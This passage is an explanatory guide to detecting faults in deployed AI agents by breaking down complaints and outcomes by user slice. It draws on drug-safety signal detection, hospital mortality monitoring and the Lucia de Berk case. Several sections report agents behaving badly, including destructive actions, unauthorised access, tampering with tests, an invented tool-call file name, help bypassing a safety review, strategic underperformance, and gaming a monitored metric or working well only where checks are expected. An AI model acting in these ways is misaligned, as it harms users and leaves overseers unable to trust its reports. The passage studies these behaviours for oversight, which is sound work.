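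Suppose a category contains *x* complaints, of which *c* are about legal tasks, and that there are *X* complaints in total, of which *C* are about legal tasks. With a constant subtracted so that a category with no excess scores zero, the formula in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* is

score = *c* ln(*c*/*x*) + (*C* − *c*) ln((*C* − *c*)/(*X* − *x*)) − *C* ln(*C*/*X*).

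The scan keeps only categories where legal tasks are over-represented. In the running example, *C* is 600 and *X* is 20,600, and the scores might be:

| Category | Legal complaints | Expected | All complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete work | 60 | 55.3 | 1,900 | 0.2 |
| – Skipped step | 30 | 12.5 | 430 | 9.0 |
| – – Skipped an approval | 11 | 4.4 | 150 | 3.6 |
| – – Left out a document | 10 | 4.4 | 150 | 2.7 |
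| – – Didn't check a deadline | 9 | 3.8 | 130 | 2.6 |

The middle level stands out most, because it combines three related problems without the unrelated complaints in the broader category.

To check whether a score of 9.0 is surprising, a computer creates thousands of random data sets in which legal complaints follow the same pattern as all the others. It scans each one and records the highest score anywhere in the tree. The p-value is the share of data sets, counting the real one, whose highest score is at least 9.0. Because every random data set goes through the same search, the p-value accounts for testing many overlapping categories. With a few hundred categories, chance would often produce a score of 3.6 somewhere but would very rarely produce 9.0.

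*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, traces the method to a 2003 proposal by Martin Kulldorff for disease surveillance. Researchers first used it to detect drug-safety signals in 2013. The review warns that TreeScan is as vulnerable to confounding as other signal-detection methods, so a category that stands out still needs investigation.

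### How often signals prove real

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly reported 603 potential safety signals from its database between 2008 and 2019. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) found that the FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021. Of those 413, 322 (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

Regulatory action doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The researchers also searched for published studies on signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant research on 57 resolved signals, and it supported the FDA's decision in only 17 cases. They suggest that the FDA may have had unpublished evidence or may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Much of the literature was reports on individual patients, so many of the other signals may be real but poorly studied.

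European figures give a better idea of how many signals drop out earlier. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. EMA had validated 33 of those 60, or about one for every 36 potential signals its staff reviewed, although the reviewed and validated counts don't track exactly the same signals. Some of the potential signals came from sources other than reports, such as scientific papers.

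Someone screening complaints about an agent should therefore expect to dismiss most of the flags. The FDA's 78% covers only signals the agency had decided to publish, so it is not a fair estimate of the share of flags that would prove real.

### When the number of users is known

Unlike a drug regulator, an operator often knows how many people in each group use the product. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It flags a group whose share of the reports is more than β times its share of all users.

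The link between reports and harm follows from a simple identity:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm, including mistaken reports, divided by the average number. If the analyst assumes that relative reporting is at most *b*, a flagged group's relative risk must be at least β/*b*. For example, if no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and one group files reports at 1.75 times the average rate, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

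This test can separate the two workloads in the earlier example. Legal tasks accounted for 30 of the 430 complaints about skipped steps, or 7.0%. If they were 1% of all tasks, they drew about seven times their share of these complaints. Even if lawyers were three times as likely as the average user to report a skipped step, the agent would be skipping steps in legal work at least 2.3 times as often as average. If legal tasks were 9.1% of all tasks, they drew only 0.77 times their share, and there would be no signal.

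The value of *b* has to come from outside the reports. An operator could estimate it by having experts check a random sample of tasks in a few groups and counting how many of the defects led to a complaint.

### Replaying the reports on COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues tested their method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Doctors now know that the vaccines raised this risk in young men. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, went through the 2021 reports in the order they arrived, and checked after each one whether any group was over-represented.

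They compared three sequential tests, all with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false flag. One used betting, like the test for comparing outcomes between groups. The other two tracked a group's share of the reports directly. Of these, the approximate version is reliable only once there are enough reports, so the team made it wait for at least 25, while the strict version is valid from the first report. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first:

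| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 34 reports (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Strict | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |

The method next identified boys aged 12 to 17, after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators did not authorise vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Dai and colleagues conclude that their method could have identified the problem with less data than researchers used.

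The order of the reports made some difference. When the team shuffled them 100 times with β = 2, the approximate test flagged a group within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 and the strict test in about 20. The correction for multiple groups delayed the alarms only slightly.

Unlike analysts running a live system, the team doing the replay already knew to look at myocarditis, although they suggest that doctors' early case studies could have pointed an analyst to it at the time. They had no vaccination figures for combinations of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying the share for each age group by the share for each sex.

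What an alarm shows also depends on the team's assumption that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. If so, a group with more than double its share of reports must include some real cases. The test doesn't show how many, or whether the vaccine caused them, since some myocarditis occurs without vaccination. The team didn't adjust for each group's normal rate of myocarditis because it was tiny, at most about two cases per million doses.

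### Mortgage denials and unreliable reports

The team's second experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019, where the records show who was actually harmed. Harm meant being denied a loan despite having low debts relative to income. The news site The Markup had already found racial disparities in these data. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

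Nobody had filed reports, so the team simulated them in three ways. In the first, denied applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, so most complaints were justified. In the second, everyone who was denied a loan reported it. In the third, applicants with weaker finances were more likely to report. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings:

| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of flagged group |
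|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Less reliable reporting triggered alarms sooner, but usually for groups that had suffered less harm, so a fast alarm does not necessarily indicate a serious problem. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. The team therefore recommends starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate, which is statistically valid with these tests.

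The groups that the betting test flagged had higher risks than the theory guaranteed. When applicants with weak finances reported most, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average. At β = 1.8, the theory would then guarantee a relative risk of only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, so a flagged group could have below-average harm. The flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.76. This result is encouraging, but it depends on how reporting and harm happened to be related in these data.

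The choice of test mattered more here than with the vaccines. The approximate test was much faster, but in one setting the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The strict test sometimes raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The betting test was the best compromise, though it would still be slow for small groups. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, these tests tend to flag the larger one first.

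### The case for collecting reports about AI systems

These tests are useful only if someone collects the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems need a counterpart to VAERS. People would report bad experiences with a specific system, an organisation would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

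It mainly argues that users notice problems that developers don't anticipate, but often can't tell whether their own experience is part of a pattern. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly on social media because the problem affected all kinds of users and gave them funny or alarming things to post. A fault that affects a small group in a dull way is unlikely to go viral, so finding it would require a deliberate system.

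Dai and colleagues also argue that complaints need to be analysed together, as well as collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from such patterns. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for vaccines with unusually many reports of a given problem, and have discovered several side effects this way.

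Crowdsourced studies of algorithms also suggest that combined reports can lead to action, but the examples are too few and too different to show how often. Mozilla collected data from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

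The paper acknowledges several problems. People may file false reports to manipulate the results, or may not bother to report. A developer that runs the scheme can fix faults directly, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. An independent organisation has less reason to hide them, but it may run out of money and usually knows little beyond what the reports contain. Having a customer run the scheme can sometimes be a good compromise. For example, a hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments could collect doctors' corrections and learn that the tool makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule.

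Developers could make independent schemes much more useful by publishing how many tasks their agents do in each broad slice. Outside analysts could then compare each slice's share of reports with its share of use, instead of relying on the PRR.

### What a public collection of incidents can support

People post thousands of complaints about agents online. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 of them, from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, as "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 1,566 as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 45 as tampering with tests. It rated 79% of all incidents as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

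The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks agents did or what share of incidents people posted. If agents had done 100 million tasks over the same period, 3,607 incidents would be one in 28,000. If they had done 10 billion, it would be one in 2.8 million. Severe cases make up 3.4% of the published reports, but they may be overrepresented, because people are probably more likely to write about a deleted database than a clumsy edit.

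For the same reason, the collection can't show whether agents are getting worse. The site charts the severity of each month's reports as percentages. The share of severe reports could rise because severe incidents became more common, or because users got tired of reporting minor ones. A LessWrong post with the same title predicts that such problems will become more frequent and more severe unless developers act. That may be right, but the post bases its prediction on how developers train agents and how much work companies will give them, not on a trend in the reports. The post also calls all of the incidents reward hacking, which it defines broadly enough to include overeagerness, while the site gives only 217 of them that label.

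Analysts could use the collection for a cautious disproportionality analysis if they identified the agent in each report. Suppose 60 of 200 reports about one agent described destructive actions, compared with 562 of the other 3,407. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be 1.8. It might be high because the agent is more destructive, because its users give it more access to their files, or because one dramatic story prompted others to post. Analysts would need to remove duplicate accounts of the same event and check a sample of the labels before relying on the ratio.

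The collection is more useful as a source of ideas. An operator can read the reports, pick out behaviours that its own monitoring would miss, and count them in its own logs, where it knows the number of tasks. The reports are unverified, but this matters little here because the operator checks each idea against its own data. But the reports come mostly from places where programmers gather, so the collection will contain few examples of faults that affect other kinds of user.

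More carefully documented collections also reflect who reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may exist only because Anthropic published more detail. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. But METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch, and an agent that had erased the evidence would have been especially hard to catch.

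## Telling misbehaviour from innocent explanations

A flag, whether it comes from complaints or from an operator's own logs, means that a slice looks worse than its baseline. Many flags are due to chance. Suppose two of an agent's 200 slices have a real fault, and the operator tests every slice at the 5% level with 80% power. On average, the test flags 1.6 of the two faulty slices and 9.9 of the 198 sound ones, so about 14% of the 11.5 flags point to a real fault.

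This may seem low, because it is tempting to read the 5% level as a 5% chance that a flag is false. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, guidance for the Royal Statistical Society on suspected medical misconduct, illustrate the mistake with a test for a disease. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, only about one in 12 people who test positive is ill, because there are so many more healthy people to produce false positives. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

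odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Two of the 200 slices are faulty, so the odds that any given slice is faulty are 2 to 198 before any test. A flag is 16 times as likely in a faulty slice as in a sound one (80% against 5%), so the odds after a flag are 32 to 198, a probability of 14%. If the same slice is flagged again on the next month's data, the odds become 512 to 198, a probability of 72%. A stricter threshold would also make flags more reliable. With 1,000 tasks per slice and a Bonferroni correction for 200 slices, about 97% of flags would mark real faults.

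But a "real" flag in this sense means only that the slice's defect rate differs from the baseline. The agent may be working just as well as before on harder tasks.

### How case mix creates and hides gaps

Case mix is the blend of easy and hard tasks in a slice. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, whoever the user is. Its success rate will be 81% for a group with 70% hard tasks and 89% for a group with 30% hard tasks, even though it treats both groups alike.

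Case mix can also hide unequal treatment. In the table, the agent's success rate is five points lower for group C than for group A on both easy and hard tasks, but group C has the higher overall success rate because a larger share of its tasks are easy.

| Group | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 70% | 81% |
| B | 95% | 75% | 30% | 89% |
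| C | 90% | 70% | 30% | 84% |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An operator who looked only at the last column would investigate group A, where nothing is wrong, before group C.

### Standardisation and its limits

Standardisation recalculates each slice's rate as if every slice had the same case mix:

standardised rate = Σ (standard share of tasks at difficulty *k* × slice's rate at difficulty *k*)

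If the standard mix is half easy and half hard, groups A and B both score 85% and group C scores 80%.

A small slice may have too few hard tasks to give a reliable rate for them. The operator can then compare the slice's total failures with the number expected at baseline rates:

ratio = observed failures / Σ (slice's tasks at difficulty *k* × baseline failure rate at difficulty *k*)

In 1,000 tasks, group C would have 160 failures. At other users' failure rates, it would have 110 (700 × 5% + 300 × 25%), so its ratio of actual to expected failures is 1.45. Group A would have 190 failures, the same as expected, so its ratio is 1.

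Neither formula can adjust for difficulty that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of hard tasks with typed documents and 55% of those with scans. If scans make up 20% of hard tasks in most slices but 60% in one, success on hard tasks will be 75% in most slices and 65% in that one. Unless the logs distinguish scans from typed documents, the 10-point gap will remain after standardisation and look like unequal treatment.

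Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined an English hospital whose ratio of observed to expected deaths rose from 1.05 to 1.30 in a year. Observed deaths had barely changed, but expected deaths had fallen. Staff were recording fewer secondary diagnoses per patient, which made patients look healthier. The patients' average age was stable and their stays were getting longer, so they probably weren't healthier. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the rise this explained, but they recommend plotting observed and expected deaths separately before looking for causes. An operator should plot observed and expected defects separately too, since a log that stops recording attachments could make an agent's tasks look easier.

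Adjusting for the wrong feature can hide a real fault. Suppose an operator measures difficulty by the number of messages in a conversation. An agent that confuses Portuguese speakers will have longer conversations with them, so their tasks will look harder, and standardisation will remove the gap in outcomes that the confusion caused. Measures of difficulty should use only what was known before the agent started work.

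Adjustment may matter less when an operator compares a slice with its own past. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* examined deaths after heart surgery in New York State. Crude and adjusted rates agreed only moderately on which hospitals to investigate, but well on which changes over time were unusual.

### The order of an investigation

Mohammed and Stevens describe a programme in Queensland that investigates high hospital death rates in a fixed order, starting with questions about the data and only later examining the quality of care. A similar order suits AI agents, because the early checks are cheap and may make the later ones unnecessary:

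1. Check the logging and labels. The operator looks for changes in what the logs record, and has experts regrade some tasks in case the LLM judge makes more mistakes in this slice.
2. Adjust for case mix. If the gap disappears, recorded differences in difficulty are probably enough to explain it.
3. Confirm the gap on fresh data, with the slice, outcome and test fixed in advance. This makes chance an unlikely explanation.
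4. Run paired replays. These can establish that a particular feature, such as the client's name, changes the agent's work.
5. Read transcripts from the flagged slice and from a matched slice with similar tasks. This can reveal what goes wrong, such as a tool that fails or a ticket that the agent closes too early.
6. Test the suspected cause by removing it and checking whether the fault goes away.

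Alerts from the CUSUM system for English hospitals give some idea of what such investigations find. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, reviewed 154 alerts that the national regulator had asked hospitals to investigate:

| Hospital's finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Problems with care | 51 |
| Problems with care and with the coding of diagnoses | 55 |
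| Coding problems only | 22 |
| Unusual case mix | 3 |
| No improvement needed | 17 |
| No review or no stated cause | 6 |

Half of the alerts involved clinical coding problems, which supports checking the data first. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases, but thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. These figures are hard to interpret, because hospitals investigated themselves and mostly reviewed patients from the period of the alert. Careful reviewers might find something to improve in any set of notes. The same applies to agent transcripts, so reviewers need a matched slice for comparison.

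Hospitals with repeated alerts for the same condition reported problems with care less often than those with single alerts (52% versus 75%). Repeated alerts are good evidence against chance, but a lasting innocent cause, such as unusually sick patients, will also produce them.

### Designing a paired replay

A paired replay runs the same task again with only one feature changed. Each task is compared with itself, so the method controls for differences in task difficulty, even unrecorded ones.

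Suppose a coding agent seems to skip tests for one client. The operator draws 400 of that client's tasks at random and runs each one twice, once with the client's real name and once with an invented name of similar length. The sample should include tasks that went well, because many failed tasks would succeed on a second run by chance, even with the name unchanged. Both versions need to be new runs with the same model and settings, and graders shouldn't know which version they are seeing.

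Everything else the agent encounters, including files and search results, should stay the same. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) shows why, using a model that consults stored notes. Correcting some of the notes seemed to lower accuracy on one set of problems by 3 points, because the model was also retrieving different notes in each run. When the researchers made it retrieve the same notes in each run, the corrections raised accuracy by 1.5 points. For an agent that changes files or sends messages, the operator needs a separate copy of the whole working environment for each run.

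The 400 pairs might come out like this:

| | Defect with invented name | No defect with invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Defect with real name | 44 | 36 |
| No defect with real name | 12 | 308 |

The defect rate is 20% with the real name and 14% with the invented one. The 44 tasks that failed both times and the 308 that succeeded both times contain no information about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other two counts, *b* = 36 and *c* = 12:

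χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

This gives χ² = 11.0 and a p-value of about 0.0009. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 9.3. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) uses the same test to compare two ways of answering exam questions with language models. One method alone was right on 45 questions, and the other alone on 16, which gives χ² = 12.85 and a p-value of 0.0003.

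An operator who runs each version of a task several times should average the results for each task before comparing them, since repeated runs of one task aren't independent.

### Why a replay needs a harmless edit

Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, so the operator also needs to measure the effect of an irrelevant change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The difference was well within the range of chance, but someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model was sensitive to gender.

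Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affected medical advice from two Llama models. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, because larger paraphrases changed more answers. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five were tests of the smaller model in which the edit added expressive language, such as "really" and exclamations. Rerunning the unchanged prompt was not a sufficient control, because 14 of 24 comparisons showed effects larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with paraphrases.

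The edits may still have had an effect. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. Both make a real effect harder to detect.

The direction of the changes can be more informative than their number. In the client example, changing the name altered the outcome of 48 tasks. Suppose a harmless rewording also altered 48, but made 25 worse and 23 better. Only the name change would consistently make the work worse. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but describing the person as a woman consistently shifted the model's answers towards "nurse".

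The operator can also reverse the replay by adding the client's real name to other clients' tasks. If the agent skips tests on those tasks too, the name is enough to cause the fault. If it doesn't, the fault may depend on both the name and something in the client's own work.

### From a gap to a cause

Once a replay has identified a feature that matters, further edits can narrow down why. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each case. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model about what the code did.

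Some of the other cases looked more like misconduct. One model invented a file name in a tool call. The system traced this to an instruction to reply with "NO other text", and without that instruction the model pointed out that the file was missing. Another model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often bad behaviour has such a simple trigger.

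Operators should treat an agent's stated reasons, or the output of a tool that reads its internal activity, as hypotheses to test, however convincing they seem. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their system's written explanations are probably partly wrong, and they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead. They also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Similar tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a habit.

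The table lists results that would support four common explanations:

| Explanation | What a paired replay would probably show | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in a tool or other software | The fault follows a file type or tool, whoever the client is | Fix the tool, or give another model the same one |
| Learned bias | The fault follows a name or writing style that is irrelevant to the task | Try related names and styles |
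| Wrong goal | The fault appears where the intended goal and a substitute require different actions | Change which action serves the substitute |
| Strategic behaviour | The fault depends on what the agent expects to happen as a result of its work | Change whether the agent expects checks, or what it is told will follow from good work |

The explanations can overlap. An agent might learn a bias that makes it pursue the wrong goal for some clients, for example.

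Outcome statistics alone can't show intent, because all four explanations can produce the same gap. For example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found worse answers for less educated foreign users, but biased human feedback could have caused this without any intent to harm.

Even the last test in the table isn't conclusive. If an agent does better work when it expects a check, it may be withholding effort strategically, or it may have learned that prompts mentioning checks require more careful work. Strategic withholding is more likely if the agent clearly can do the task, does it badly only when that serves some identifiable goal, and takes steps to hide this. The operator would need to establish each of these separately. The operator can often fix the fault without knowing which explanation is right, but an agent that hides poor work needs much wider checks than one with a broken file converter.

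### The case of Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk spent years in prison after investigators treated a statistical gap as evidence of murder. Police arrested her in December 2001, after a child in her care died suddenly. Officials then looked back through the records of two hospitals in The Hague for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the figures used in court:

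| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, who analysed the figures at the prosecutor's request, assumed that incidents were equally likely in every shift, whichever nurse was on duty. For each ward, he calculated the probability that at least as many incidents would fall in de Berk's shifts by chance as actually did. He multiplied the result for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, and then multiplied the three probabilities together to get one in 342 million. Elffers noted that this did not by itself make her guilty.

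A court sentenced de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. The appeal court said its verdict did not rest on statistical calculations. But according to Gill and colleagues, the court required convincing proof of only one or two murders and accepted the others partly because so many incidents during her shifts seemed "very improbable".

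One of several errors in the calculation was multiplying the probabilities from different wards, which penalises nurses for working on more wards, as Meester, Collins and colleagues explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* (2008). A typical nurse with a probability of about one half on each ward would have a product of about one in 10³⁰ after 100 wards. Gill and colleagues calculated that a single test on all the data would have given a probability of one in 3.8 million.

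The figures from the children's hospital had raised the suspicion, so they couldn't provide an independent test of it. Meester and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the Red Cross data and a corrected count of de Berk's shifts. The probability was 0.022, or about one in 45, which is weak evidence that incidents were more common during her shifts.

Nurses may also differ for innocent reasons, such as how readily they call a doctor. Gill and colleagues allowed for this by letting each nurse have her own incident rate. If *t* is the number of shifts, *μ* is the average number of incidents per shift, and individual rates follow an exponential distribution, the probability of at least *k* incidents is

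(*tμ* / (1 + *tμ*))ᵏ

De Berk had 14 incidents in 201 shifts, and the average was 27 in 1,734. If incident rates vary between nurses as much as Gill and colleagues assume, the chance of an innocent nurse having at least 14 incidents in that many shifts is one in 49. This result depends heavily on how much nurses really differ, which nobody had measured. Gill and colleagues call their allowance for these differences modest, but it implies that in two out of three pairs of nurses, one would have at least twice the other's rate. An operator of AI agents can measure how much defect rates vary between sound slices, so it doesn't have to assume a figure.

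The data were unreliable too. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) reports that investigators counted incidents in de Berk's shifts but discarded some in other nurses' shifts. They also relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew she was the suspect. At the children's hospital, the one-ward probability was about one in 9 million. If investigators had missed eight incidents in the other 887 shifts, the correct figure would have been about one in 1,900.

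Another possible cause was a decision to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to de Berk's type of ward, which Green and colleagues report coincided with the rise in deaths. According to Gill and colleagues, the ward had even more incidents two years earlier, but investigators didn't learn this because the ward had a different name then.

After statisticians and others challenged the evidence, de Berk left prison in 2008 while legal proceedings continued. By 2010, new medical evidence had also weakened the case, and a court acquitted her that year.

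### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

The 2022 guidance makes eight recommendations for such cases, several of which also apply to AI agents. Green and colleagues recommend that experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital guide the investigation, because managers may prefer to blame one person rather than their own decisions. In one English neonatal ward, an increase in deaths raised suspicions of misconduct until a doctor realised that it had begun on the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula. Similarly, the team that chose an agent's tools may not consider that one of them could be broken.

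Green and colleagues also recommend that experts not be told facts they don't need. They imagine a ward where deaths double from 100 to 200 for innocent reasons after a nurse arrives. Unbiased experts would classify 10% of deaths as suspicious, giving 10 before her arrival and 20 after. If bias led them to classify 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones as suspicious, the counts would be 5 and 30, a sixfold increase instead of a twofold one.

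Reviewers of an agent's transcripts could make the same mistake. The operator should mix transcripts from the flagged and matched slices, remove client names where possible, and have reviewers record their judgments before learning which slice each transcript came from.

Under the guidance, experts should also report the size of an effect alongside its p-value and look for other kinds of supporting evidence. Medical murder is so rare that coincidence can remain the more likely explanation even when a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable under murder than under coincidence. In Harold Shipman's case, altered wills and medical records provided the supporting evidence. Faulty agents are much more common than nurses who murder patients, so an operator needs less evidence to suspect a fault. But an operator should need more evidence to suspect deliberate sabotage than to suspect a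 broken tool, because tools break far more often.

### Responding to a flag

An operator often has to respond before the investigation is finished. In the English hospital system, it took a median of 15 weeks from a death rate crossing the threshold for a letter to reach the hospital, and the regulator's case then typically stayed open for another 23 weeks.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, guidance for developers who use its models, covers flags on individual conversations instead of slices. It explains that a flag calls for review but doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. If the monitoring stops a conversation, developers should halt further actions, avoid retrying automatically, keep the records, and compare what the agent did with the intended work. They also need to review any changes the agent made, because stopping it doesn't undo them.

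For a flagged slice, the operator has three main options:

| Response | If the flag is false | If the fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Little is lost | Users are exposed to the fault for longer |
| Restrict the agent in that slice | Those users get slower or more limited service | Most of the harm stops |
| Roll back to an earlier version | All users lose the new version's improvements | The harm stops only if the earlier version didn't have the fault |

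Both kinds of error can be costly. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* notes that patients may avoid a hospital labelled as a poor performer, while missing a real problem can endanger them. If *P* is the probability that the fault is real, and restricting the agent would prevent the harm, a restriction is worthwhile when

*P* / (1 − *P*) > cost of an unnecessary restriction / cost of leaving a real fault in place

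At the 14% probability of a real fault from the opening example, a restriction is worthwhile if leaving a real fault in place would do more than about six times as much harm as restricting a sound agent. Requiring human approval for refunds in one slice might easily meet this threshold, but withdrawing the agent from everyone who writes in Portuguese might not, because the users whom the monitoring is supposed to protect would lose access to it. If a second month of data raises the probability to 72%, restricting the agent is worthwhile even if an unnecessary restriction would do twice as much harm as leaving the fault in place.

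If the operator keeps watching, it should set a date for the next test and decide in advance what result would lead to a restriction. If it restricts the agent or rolls it back, it should keep recording outcomes in the affected slice. A defect rate that stays high under the earlier version would suggest that the update wasn't the cause.

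## Agents that adapt to being measured: lessons from fraud detection

The calculations so far assume that an agent does the same work whether or not anyone is counting its defects. If that assumption fails, how much this weakens the method depends on how the agent came to react to measurement.

Some agents don't adapt to being measured. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not anyone recorded its score, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code because of how CrowdStrike graded it. Faults like these don't change when the operator looks for them, so only the amount and quality of the data limit how well disaggregated monitoring can catch them.

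If a developer trained the agent on the same metric that the operator monitors, the agent may have learned to game the metric without knowing that it is monitored. Training favours whatever raises the metric, including work that only looks good, as happened when GPT-4o was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The metric then becomes less informative in every slice, but outcomes that weren't used in training keep most of their value as evidence of how well the agent works.

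An agent may also change its behaviour depending on what it expects someone to check. This weakens the method most, because a breakdown of outcomes that shows no problems might show only that the agent works well where it expects a check. But the agent has to predict the checks correctly, and the operator can make them hard to predict.

### How training on a metric makes it less informative

Suppose an LLM judge grades all 200,000 monthly tasks. To keep the numbers simple, it raises no false alarms and catches 90% of defects, so it records 9,000 of the 10,000. The developer then trains the agent to avoid recorded defects until only 1,800 remain. The agent may have learned to do the work properly, or it may have fixed half of the 7,200 missing defects and turned the rest into defects that the judge doesn't notice:

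| | Before training | Training fixes the faults | Training hides half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 10,000 (5%) | 2,800 (1.4%) | 6,400 (3.2%) |
| Defects the judge records | 9,000 (4.5%) | 1,800 (0.9%) | 1,800 (0.9%) |
| Share of defects the judge catches | 90% | 64% | 28% |

The judge's reported defect rate is 0.9% in both cases, although one agent produces more than twice as many real defects as the other. The judge's sensitivity falls even when training actually fixes the faults, because training removes the defects the judge can detect and leaves the 1,000 it can't. A correction that still used the old sensitivity of 90% would put the true rate at 1.0% in both cases.

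Training can also hide faults more in some slices than in others, which would conceal a real gap between slices, just as a judge's uneven errors can.

Schools have had a similar problem with high-stakes tests. Jacob and Levitt (2002) note in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that much of the improvement on such tests does not carry over to other standardised tests that seem to measure the same skills. A second measure that nobody trained on can therefore show how much of an improvement is real.

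### Deposits of just under $10,000

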